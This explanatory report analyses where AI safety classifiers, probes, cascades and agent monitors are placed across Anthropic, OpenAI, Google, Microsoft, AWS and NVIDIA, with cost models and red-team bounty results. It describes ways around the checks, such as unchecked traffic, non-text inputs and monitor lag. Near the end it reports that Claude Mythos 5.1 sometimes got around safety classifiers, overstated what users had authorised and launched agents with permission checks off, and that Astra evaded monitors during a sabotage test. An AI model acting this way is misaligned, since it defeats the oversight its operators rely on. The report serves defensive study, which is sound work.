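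Anthropic's first redesign replaced both classifiers with the exchange classifier described earlier, which reads the request first and then the response in batches. It can therefore still block a request early and stop the response at any point. Like the 2025 design, it has nowhere to escalate a doubtful case.

The researchers reused their existing input classifier, which they found also worked well on exchanges. It can store its computation on the earlier text, so it doesn't have to process the whole request again for every batch. It still used about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model had replaced the smaller one that checked responses.

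### A smaller classifier first

The next design was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first escalates about 10% of traffic to the second, which is about three times as large and built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

A false alarm from the first classifier uses some extra compute but does not cause a refusal. The researchers could therefore set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests, even though it also flagged harmless exchanges. The second classifier had to be much more selective, so they set its threshold to flag only 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

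### A probe whose score still counts

In the production design, an activation probe replaces the first classifier. It reads Claude's activations at every token of the exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. In most cascades, the second check would now decide alone. Here the system combines both scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

These are raw scores, before the system converts them into probabilities. Suppose the system blocks exchanges with a combined score above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the exchange continues. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier still gives −3, the combined score is 0.85 and the system blocks the exchange. If the probe doesn't escalate an exchange, the probe's score alone determines the outcome.

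The probe uses activations from all of the model's layers. Like the selected Gemini probe, it averages its raw scores over a short window, which during training is the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Much shorter and much longer windows both let more attacks through. In live use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it only has to store one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

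Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin identically. If the training method penalises mistakes equally at every token, it pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to tokens where the probe's score is high. The loss for an exchange, which training tries to minimise, is

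L = Σ wₜ × ℓₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here ℓₜ is the ordinary penalty at token t, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second formula sums over all the scored tokens. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

Suppose an exchange has two scored tokens. The probe gives −4 to the first and 3 to the second, so it classifies the opening as harmless and the later text as harmful.

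| Correct label for the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | 1.53 | 3.05 |

Equal weights penalise the probe heavily for the harmless opening even when it correctly recognises the harm that follows. The new weights almost remove that penalty and double the penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. This suits a system where a single flag stops the response.

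In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, smoothing and weighting each helped, and the probe did best with both, missing about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. It also needs very little computation. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

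### Why the probe and the classifier miss different things

The researchers compared how the checks ranked the same attacks. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier agreed less in their rankings than the two external classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and used less compute.

A likely reason is that the two external classifiers do much the same job. Both are language models that interpret the text from scratch, while the probe uses what Claude has already computed as it reads the request and writes the answer. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find Claude's internal states harder to manipulate than the final text. The experiments are stronger evidence for the lower overlap than for this explanation, because the researchers did not test what causes the overlap to be lower. All the checks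 learned from similar examples, so different training data is probably not the main reason.

Agreement between rankings is also only a rough guide to shared blind spots, because two checks can rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few. The combined scores' better result is more direct evidence. The researchers chose the weights that did best on their test data, which would slightly favour the combination, but equal weights worked almost as well.

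As the chat example showed, low overlap is a disadvantage in a plain cascade, but escalating generously reduces this problem. The production system sends about 110 times as much traffic to the classifier as it finally refuses, so the classifier can correct the probe on many doubtful exchanges. This also takes more compute than the best laboratory result, in which a cascade of this kind stopped more attacks than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. At 5.5% escalation, the production system uses about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on all traffic.

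### What the moves cost

The table compares all four designs. For the 2025 design, it uses a newer version that covers the same broad range of weapons as the others, and it sets that version's compute at 100.

| Design | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
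| Probe, then combined scores | 3.5 | 0.050% |

We can check these costs against the formula for a cascade. Suppose the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. The first costs a third of a unit and escalates 10% of exchanges, so the total is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The cascade should therefore use 43% as much compute as running the second classifier on everything, and the first stage should account for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of that compute. Cunningham and colleagues report the same 77%.

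The formula predicts total compute less accurately. According to the researchers, the newer second classifier alone used a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier, which would put the newer one at 50 on the table's scale. The formula then gives about 21.7 for the cascade, but the reported figure is 27.8. If the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives 50 × 0.055, or 2.75, for the production system, but the reported figure is 3.5.

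Both reported compute figures are a little over a quarter higher than predicted, which suggests a common cause. If the second classifier's compute were about 64 instead of 50, the formula would give 27.7 for the cascade and 3.5 for the production system. The stated threefold saving may be overstated, or it may leave out some of the compute needed to run the classifier in practice. The formula correctly predicts that the production system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade.

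Moving the checks accounts for only part of the reduction in compute. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 between the exchange classifier and the cascade, but a newer classifier and more efficient software contributed at least as much to that drop as the cascade did. Replacing the first classifier with a probe then cut compute by a further factor of eight, almost entirely because of the new design.

Anthropic puts the production system's overhead at roughly 1% of the compute for Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the external classifier would use the same amount of compute but the model would use less.

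### Did refusals really fall by 87%?

The 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure different things, although Anthropic describes the change between them as an 87% drop in refusals. The first is the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations (about 19 extra refusals), from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The second is the share of queries that the production system, which covers a wider range of weapons, flagged during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. One conversation can contain many queries, so a rate per query will usually be lower than a rate per conversation.

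The table gives a better comparison. The refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. The exchange classifier and the cascade had even lower rates, and the final redesign seems to have increased refusals by almost 40% compared with the cascade. Even this comparison is rough, because the measurements come from different times and from traffic to different models.

However, the original 0.38% figure may make the 2025 design look better than it was. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the wider range of weapons, the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Later changes to the training data and thresholds may have reduced refusals more than moving the checks did.

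The extra refusals in the production system are probably a good trade. It refuses about 140 more queries per million than the cascade. If 100 on the compute scale is still about 23.7% of the compute needed to run Claude, it also saves enough compute over those million queries to generate about 58,000 responses. Ignoring any difference in escapes, the production system is better unless a false refusal is worse than wasting about 410 responses. The chat example assumed a false refusal was only as bad as wasting 10.

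### Paid attacks on each design

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack all four designs. The attackers looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a serious failure when a method worked on more than five questions and the answers had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

| Design | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts |
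|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then combined scores | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The failure rate fell by more than half when the exchange classifier replaced the separate checks, but this could easily be luck. The two designs had 15 failures between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the attempts. If the designs were equally strong, each failure would have had a 24.5% chance of happening to the exchange classifier. The chance that it would have had two failures or fewer is

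Σ C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, 1 and 2

which is about 0.25. A difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would therefore appear about one time in four, even if it were no better.

Pooling the three later designs gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts. If all four designs were equally strong, we would expect about 12 of the 21 failures to fall on the later three, and the chance of 8 or fewer would be about 0.04. This suggests that the later systems are stronger as a group, but it doesn't show which redesign helped. The production system's single failure is no evidence that adding the probe made the system stronger, because at the combined rate for the exchange classifier and the cascade, it would have had one failure or none about half the time.

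The probabilities of 0.25 and 0.04 are correct only if attempts are independent. But one person can send thousands of similar attempts and find several versions of the same weakness, so failures probably come in clusters. Clustering makes large differences more likely to arise by chance, so the true probabilities are probably higher.

Several other things changed along with the position of the checks:

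| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Cascade | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main classifier built from | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
| Test questions | Original eight | Original eight | Four replaced | Four replaced |
| Bounty rules | Original | Original | Revised | Revised |

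Cunningham and colleagues doubt that changing the guarded model between the first two trials mattered much, because the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The later changes could more plausibly have affected the results. A newer classifier could have stopped more attacks wherever it was placed, and the four new questions could have been easier or harder to get the model to answer.

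The new bounty rules could also have affected the results in either direction. Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, gave attackers practice questions with marking guides, and stopped charging their attempts against a limited credit, all of which should have helped them. But it also paid less for methods that worked on fewer questions, so some attackers may not have bothered to submit a method that worked on six of the eight questions, even though it would have counted as a serious failure.

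Even the number of attempts depends partly on the classifiers. The researchers counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. A stricter system would refuse more queries, so more users could pass the 5% threshold and be counted, which would lower the system's failure rate per attempt.

The time attackers needed doesn't establish which design is strongest either. Four methods worked on all eight questions against the separate classifiers, and took an average of 27 hours to find by the attackers' own estimates. The only such method against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The average serious failure took 33 hours for the cascade, and the only one for the production system took 30. Anthropic's researchers note that 30 hours is the longest minimum time for any of the four designs, but the fastest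 of 13 successful attackers will usually be quicker than a single successful attacker, even if the systems are equally strong.

No one in the paid trial found a method that worked on all eight questions against the production system. But experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods against the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

More recent results suggest that paid human attackers can be a weak test. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company built an automated attacker and compared it with people who attacked its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of production classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human attackers took weeks or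 months. A low failure rate in the earlier trials is therefore weak evidence that the same systems would withstand an attacker with tools like these.

### What happens after a flag

Anthropic kept changing the system after it published the four designs. In a February 2026 risk report, it wrote that it had repeatedly changed its classifiers to make them stronger and cheaper, and that it generally ran a separate bug bounty before any significant change.

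The biggest change Anthropic has described since then is that the system no longer refuses flagged requests. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, with classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of them flags a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which answers instead.

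The fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user usually still gets an answer. It is similar to the rewriting system that Hu and colleagues tested, except that a different model writes the whole response. Anthropic also set a strict threshold, and the classifiers flagged something in just under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This rate is not comparable with the earlier 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and the new classifiers cover many more topics. The fallback also makes misses on the second model less serious, if that model is less able to help with the task.

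Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the strict threshold as a "safety margin." Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

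The margin was especially wide in biology: Fable 5 initially sent almost every biology query to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks, which by then went to Opus 5, by about 85% in the company's tests. The improvement seems to have come mainly from a better definition of harmless content, with no change in the check's position.

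Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) says the model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Its cybersecurity classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model is better at hacking.

Anthropic's use of checks after the session has been less steady. In May 2025, it planned to use more powerful classifiers offline to find attacks that the live ones had missed. Offline classifiers can take longer and use more compute because no user is waiting. By February 2026, Anthropic had made this a lower priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. With Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. In July, it again listed offline monitoring among its cybersecurity safeguards. Late checks may be more useful when they look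 for patterns that can't be detected from a single exchange.

### Traffic that no check reads

All the failure rates above apply only when the classifiers are running, and on some traffic they were not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises the company's August 2026 risk report, which disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the biology classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 contractors used these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

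Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts for harmful biological content. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, plus 30 chosen at random from those exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably had not increased real-world risk, but that other such gaps were more likely than it had thought.

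The effect of such a gap is easy to add to the cost model. If a share u of harmful traffic avoids a check that has a miss rate m, the overall miss rate is

u + (1 − u)m

If a classifier misses 2% of the harmful traffic it checks, letting 1% of harmful traffic avoid the check raises the overall miss rate to almost 3%. Even with a perfect classifier, that 1% would get through. Attackers who know about the gap can send everything through it, for example by using images when a filter reads only text. thezvi (2026) similarly says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them.

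Some users are exempt from the classifiers. In February 2026, one life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users had them, and a version of Claude for US government staff with security clearances did not need the classifiers. Anthropic relies on checking who these users are before they get access, instead of checking each exchange.

The model itself can also try to get around a check. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and found rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls to finish the user's task. In some of these cases, it first overstated what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Together, these behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

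## Placement in other deployed systems

Other developers publish much less about their checks than Anthropic does. They usually document where a check runs and what it can block, but rarely how much traffic it handles, how often it makes mistakes or why they put it there. The cost model can help identify which costs would make a design sensible, but not whether the developer considered them.

### OpenAI looks for the topic first

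OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that scans every conversation for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Fast classifiers first check whether a message is about one of these subjects. If any classifier flags it, a slower language model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, checks whether the response fits one of OpenAI's threat categories. The reasoner blocks responses in the high-risk categories.

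The first stage of Anthropic's cascade estimates harm, while OpenAI's identifies only the subject of a message. Recognising biology is easier than recognising dangerous biology, so OpenAI's first stage probably misses little, but it also escalates many harmless messages. If it escalates 2% of traffic and the second-stage reasoner costs half as much as generating a response, the second stage adds only 1% to the cost of generation. For a company that sells software to biologists, almost all traffic could be escalated, which would add almost 50%.

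The first stage includes both activation classifiers and ordinary text classifiers, and a flag from any of them is enough to trigger the next stage. This suits the first stage of a cascade, where misses matter more than false alarms. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that their failures will be less correlated. This may help only partly, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that some requests are harder for every safeguard.

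The system card also reports outside tests of the model and its safeguards together. Four private organisations tried to get past them and were told which stage had blocked each attempt. They found no method that got forbidden help from the model while leaving it able to do the task. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. If 1% of biology requests were harmful, this change would be worthwhile only if missing a harmful request were at least 22 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. SecureBio's test does not show how much of the change came from the checks.

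OpenAI also applies stricter safeguards to accounts that look risky. The model refuses a wider range of their requests, and the monitors read more context. This fits the cost model because harm is more common among such accounts, so a strict threshold causes fewer false blocks for each escape it prevents.

### Probes and guard models

Google has deployed activation probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its findings informed this deployment. The cascade in which a language model classifies uncertain prompts is an experimental result, so the live system may rely on probes alone. A score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure instead of further generation, so probing the prompt allows intervention before the user sees any text.

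Meta publishes guard models for other people to install. NVIDIA lists one of them, Llama Guard, among the third-party checks that work with its toolkit. Whoever installs such a model decides what it reads, whether the user waits for its result, and what happens if it fails. Placement can matter, since Llama Guard 4 did better on responses than on requests in the BELLS-O tests.

### Filters for other companies' products

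Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models together with filters. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers on Azure, the company's cloud service, that check both the prompt and the response. If the filter blocks a prompt, the customer's software receives an error. If it blocks a response, the software receives a marker giving the reason the text is missing or incomplete.

AWS also checks both the prompt and the response on Bedrock, its service for running models. Customers choose which policies apply, and Bedrock checks a prompt against all of them at once. Customers can also mark part of the input for checking and leave out search results or earlier conversation. This avoids checking the same text repeatedly, but an attacker's instructions in an unmarked document would get past that check. Neither company describes a low-compute first stage that selects traffic for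 the main filter.

NVIDIA's toolkit lets developers put checks at five stages: on the user's input, on retrieved passages, during the dialogue, around tool calls and on the output. The dialogue checks steer a conversation over several turns, for example to keep it on permitted topics. Developers can build a cascade from these parts, but they have to decide what triggers the heavier check. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* recommends the lightest check that meets the developer's requirements. The toolkit does not need access to the model's weights, so it also works with rented models.

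NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* option starts the input check and the model at the same time, so it gives up the main saving from checking early, which is not running the model on unsafe requests. The software holds the response until the check finishes and discards it if the request was unsafe, so users see only what they would have seen if the check had run first.

In the chat example, running the input check alongside the model can be a good trade. Running the check first saves 2,800 units of generation per million requests, or $28 if a response costs one cent. If the check takes 0.3 seconds and the model takes longer, running them together saves users about 83 hours of waiting over the same million requests. Even if 2% of requests were unsafe, the figure NVIDIA uses as an illustration, the wasted generation would cost at most $200. The parallel option is still experimental and does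 not work with streaming.

### Checking text while the user reads it

When a model streams its answer, the operator can check each batch of tokens before releasing it, or release the text immediately and check it afterwards. Suppose a batch has b tokens, the model writes s tokens per second and a check takes t seconds. If the system holds each batch, the user sees the first text after

b/s + t

seconds. If the system releases every token immediately, the number of harmful tokens that can reach the user before the check stops the response is at most

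b + st

This is a full batch plus whatever the model writes while the check runs, assuming the check detects the harm in the first batch that contains any. The table uses a 1,000-token answer written at 50 tokens per second and a check that takes 0.3 seconds.

| Tokens in a batch | Wait for the first text if held | Most harmful tokens shown if released first | Checks per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
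| 50 | 1.3 seconds | 65 | 20 |
| 200 | 4.3 seconds | 215 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 20.3 seconds | 1,000 | 1 |

Small batches reduce both the wait and the exposure, but they require more checks, and each check has less text to judge by. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets a default batch of 200 tokens, and each check also rereads the last 50 tokens of the previous batch. Checking a 1,000-token answer therefore means processing 1,200 tokens, including those reread. With NVIDIA's suggested settings for faster delivery, 50 new tokens and 20 old ones, the total is 1,380.

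AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters, which would mean about 80 checks on an answer of this length. Checks also have to keep up with the model's output. In the BELLS-O tests, GPT-5.2 took about 1.1 seconds to judge a response. If it took as long on each 50-token batch and judged one batch at a time, it would fall further behind as the answer went on.

By default, Azure and Bedrock hold text until the filter has checked it. NVIDIA's software releases each batch before checking it by default but, according to NVIDIA, still waits for the batch to fill. In the example, the user would therefore see the first text only 0.3 seconds sooner, after 4 seconds instead of 4.3, and could read up to 200 harmful tokens.

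Azure's asynchronous option has no such buffer, so text appears token by token. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the harmful text (roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds of writing in the example). Microsoft suggests the asynchronous option for internal development tools and creative writing, and the default for public chatbots in regulated industries. It advises developers who choose the asynchronous option to remove harmful text already on the screen.

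Some developers seem to choose the later check mainly for speed. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, an AI SDK help page for developers, addresses complaints that text arrives slowly and in big chunks. It includes a fix reported by users, which is to switch to the asynchronous filter. On Bedrock, developers who switch to asynchronous mode also lose AWS's masking of sensitive information.

OpenAI avoids most of this trade-off in higher-risk uses. Activation classifiers monitor the model while the text streams. If they detect signs that harmful content may be coming, OpenAI pauses delivery while a second check determines whether to block the response or let it continue. For example, if the classifiers pause 5% of responses and the second check takes two seconds, the average delay is only 0.1 seconds per response, and 95% of responses aren't delayed. A cascade can therefore save time as well as compute.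 However, text that the user received before the pause remains visible.

OpenAI checks finished images before showing them. Withholding output until it has been checked is an easier choice for images than for text, because a partial image is much less useful than a partial text answer.

### When the check does not run

When a check times out or breaks, the operator can let the traffic through (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

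Azure fails open, meaning that if the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft still completes the request without filtering it and adds an error message to the result. The customer's software has to check for this message, or unfiltered text will reach users as if it had passed the filter. According to Optimizely's *Input guardrails FAQ*, the company's assistant, Opal, also fails open so that a classification error never stops anyone from using it.

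By contrast, the plugin that cdot65 documents for a security scanner blocks messages and tool calls by default when a scan fails. NVIDIA has no general rule, because the outcome depends on the check and how the developer connected it. It recommends that developers test what happens during timeouts and return a safe response when a required check cannot reach a decision. OpenAI's and AWS's descriptions of their filters do not cover failed checks.

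The chat example favours failing open, at least for accidental outages. Without any check, a million requests lead to 120 escapes. Failing closed prevents those escapes but also blocks 999,000 harmless requests. At 10 units per false block, this costs about 83,000 units per escape prevented, however long the outage lasts. Using both full checks becomes the lowest-cost option when an escape costs about 55,000 units, so an operator whose cost per escape lies between these two figures could reasonably run both checks and still let traffic through when they break.

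This changes if attackers can make the check fail, perhaps by sending inputs so long that it times out. If 1% of the unchecked requests were harmful instead of 0.1%, a million requests would lead to about 1,020 escapes, 1,000 from harmful requests and, as before, 20 from harmless ones. Failing closed would then block 990,000 harmless requests and cost only about 9,700 units per escape prevented. Failing closed also costs less for many agents, because an agent can often wait a minute and try the tool call again.

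### Before an action that nobody can undo

Stopping a chat response halfway still prevents the rest of the harm. Stopping an agent just after it has sent a payment may prevent nothing. Suppose an action is harmful with probability p, waiting for a check beforehand costs d, and a check afterwards would leave damage that costs U to put right. If both checks are equally accurate, waiting is worthwhile when

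pU > d

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and waiting for a check costs one cent. If the agent edits a file that someone could restore for $20, checking first saves an expected 0.2 cents, which is less than the wait costs, so the check can come afterwards. If the agent sends $5,000 that nobody can recover, checking first saves an expected 50 cents, so the agent should wait.

Checking only irreversible calls in advance also limits the total delay. If an agent makes 100 tool calls and each check takes two seconds, checking every call adds 200 seconds. If only three of the calls are irreversible, checking just those adds six seconds.

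*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which AWS made generally available in March 2026, checks every call that passes through its gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. The gateway compares each call with written rules before it gives the agent access. A rule can depend on the user, the tool and the details of the call, or on a score from a content filter. Simple rules probably take little time to run, so checking every call would be reasonable. But they cover only what someone thought to write down, and in one test, the rules Yang studied missed 53% of the actions they should have stopped.

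The rules can also depend on earlier actions in the same session, for example by capping total spending. Without such a cap, an agent could split a forbidden $10,000 payment into a hundred permitted payments of $100.

Microsoft offers classifiers at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. The two tool checks are in preview and work only for agents. A developer can easily turn them off by accident, because settings assigned to an agent completely replace those of its underlying model. If the agent's settings check for violence only in the user input and final output, nothing scans its tool calls for violence, even if the model's settings include that check.

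NVIDIA recommends checking a tool's name, arguments and results before the application acts on them. It also tells developers to keep permission control in the service that owns the data or account, so an attacker who tricks the model still needs that service's permission.

Human approval can come at different points. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents can pause a run before a sensitive call until a person responds. At AWS, a rule can block a transfer unless someone has already approved it in the same session, so the agent cannot skip approval. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra involves the user only after it detects a problem. In some products, the user can then review what the agent did and decide whether it should continue. This interrupts the user less often, but the agent may have already done damage by the time the user reviews its actions.

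### Monitoring beside or after the work

The Astra monitor checks the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions. It runs while the agent works and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. For example, if an agent acts every five seconds and the monitor takes 20 seconds to reach a verdict, the agent can take about four more actions in that time.

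The monitor's capabilities depend on how the customer accesses the model. OpenAI does not run it in one API, because the model there cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another API, the monitor can send an alert but cannot stop the agent, because it cannot link separate requests into one conversation.

The monitor also has a weakness that better coverage would not fix. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When testers told Astra to sabotage tasks and avoid detection, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors.

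OpenAI has moved the checks on its own agents closer to the moment when the agents act. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), in March 2026 a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that OpenAI had paused access to it.

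By September, OpenAI required monitoring of all internal work in which Astra models used tools. This monitoring alerts staff who can stop a running job. OpenAI also added tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. Longer tasks are a plausible reason for these changes, since a review at the end of an overnight session comes too late.

Later review is still useful against people who repeatedly misuse a service. Microsoft emails a customer once it has confirmed enough abuse, usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem, and can suspend access. This can prevent further responses, but it does not undo those the customer has already received.

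### Which costs would justify these designs

The table compares the main designs with the layouts in the chat example. The thresholds use that example's invented error rates, and one unit is the cost of generating a response.

| Design | Nearest layout | Costs that would make it sensible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's topic classifiers and reasoner | Cascade | An escape costs more than about 97 units, and few messages concern the risky topics |
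| Google's probes | Input check with almost no compute | An escape costs more than about 215 units |
| Azure and Bedrock filters | Both full checks | An escape costs more than about 8,400 units, or 55,000 if a probe is available |
| OpenAI's Astra monitor | Exchange check that does not hold up the agent | Waiting is expensive, and people can undo most of the damage |
| AWS's rules for tool calls | Full check before every action | Checks are cheap, and some actions are irreversible |

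The table has no row for NVIDIA's toolkit because the developer chooses where to place the checks. The threshold for Google would be higher if it were calculated with the probe's measured false-alarm rate, which was above the 0.2% used in the example.

Full checks on both prompts and responses in ordinary chat are the hardest to explain. If a response costs one cent, they make sense only when an escape costs at least $84, or $550 if a probe is available. Many escapes in low-risk chat, such as a mildly violent answer, probably do much less harm than that. Azure filters both prompts and responses by default, although Hu and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft, found that adding an input filter to the output filter prevented very little harm in real traffic.

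This may be partly because the two checks do different jobs. NVIDIA recommends input checks for detecting attacks and output checks for verifying facts. Private information may need checks at both ends, because an input check can keep a user's details from reaching the model and an output check can stop the model from revealing someone else's. The chat example counts only one kind of harm, so it undervalues using both checks.

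Legal liability may be another reason. Microsoft offers customers some protection against copyright claims, and may require them to use its filter for copied code to qualify. With the asynchronous filter, text that Microsoft flags only after delivery may lose that protection, so a late check can create legal risk for the customer even if the reader comes to no harm.

A cloud company also has to choose one default for customers with very different costs. The same filter might protect a children's tutoring service and an internal tool for programmers. A strict default that customers can relax may be safer for the company, because some customers might forget to strengthen a weak one. Microsoft lets customers change their settings but requires approval to turn the main content filters off.

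The choice between a probe and a separate filter may also depend on how many models a company hosts. AWS can use the same filter with any text or image model on Bedrock, while OpenAI has to train its activation classifiers separately for each model. For a company with dozens of models, this extra work could outweigh the compute that probes save.

Some checks may exist partly to produce records. Investigators can learn from a blocked prompt that someone tried to misuse the system, even if the model would have refused anyway. AWS logs every decision about a tool call so that security and compliance staff can audit it. Those staff can also set rules for all of a company's agents without changing the agents' code. When separate teams are responsible for the model, the product and security, each may add its own check, and nobody may be responsible for finding out whether two checks catch the same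 things.
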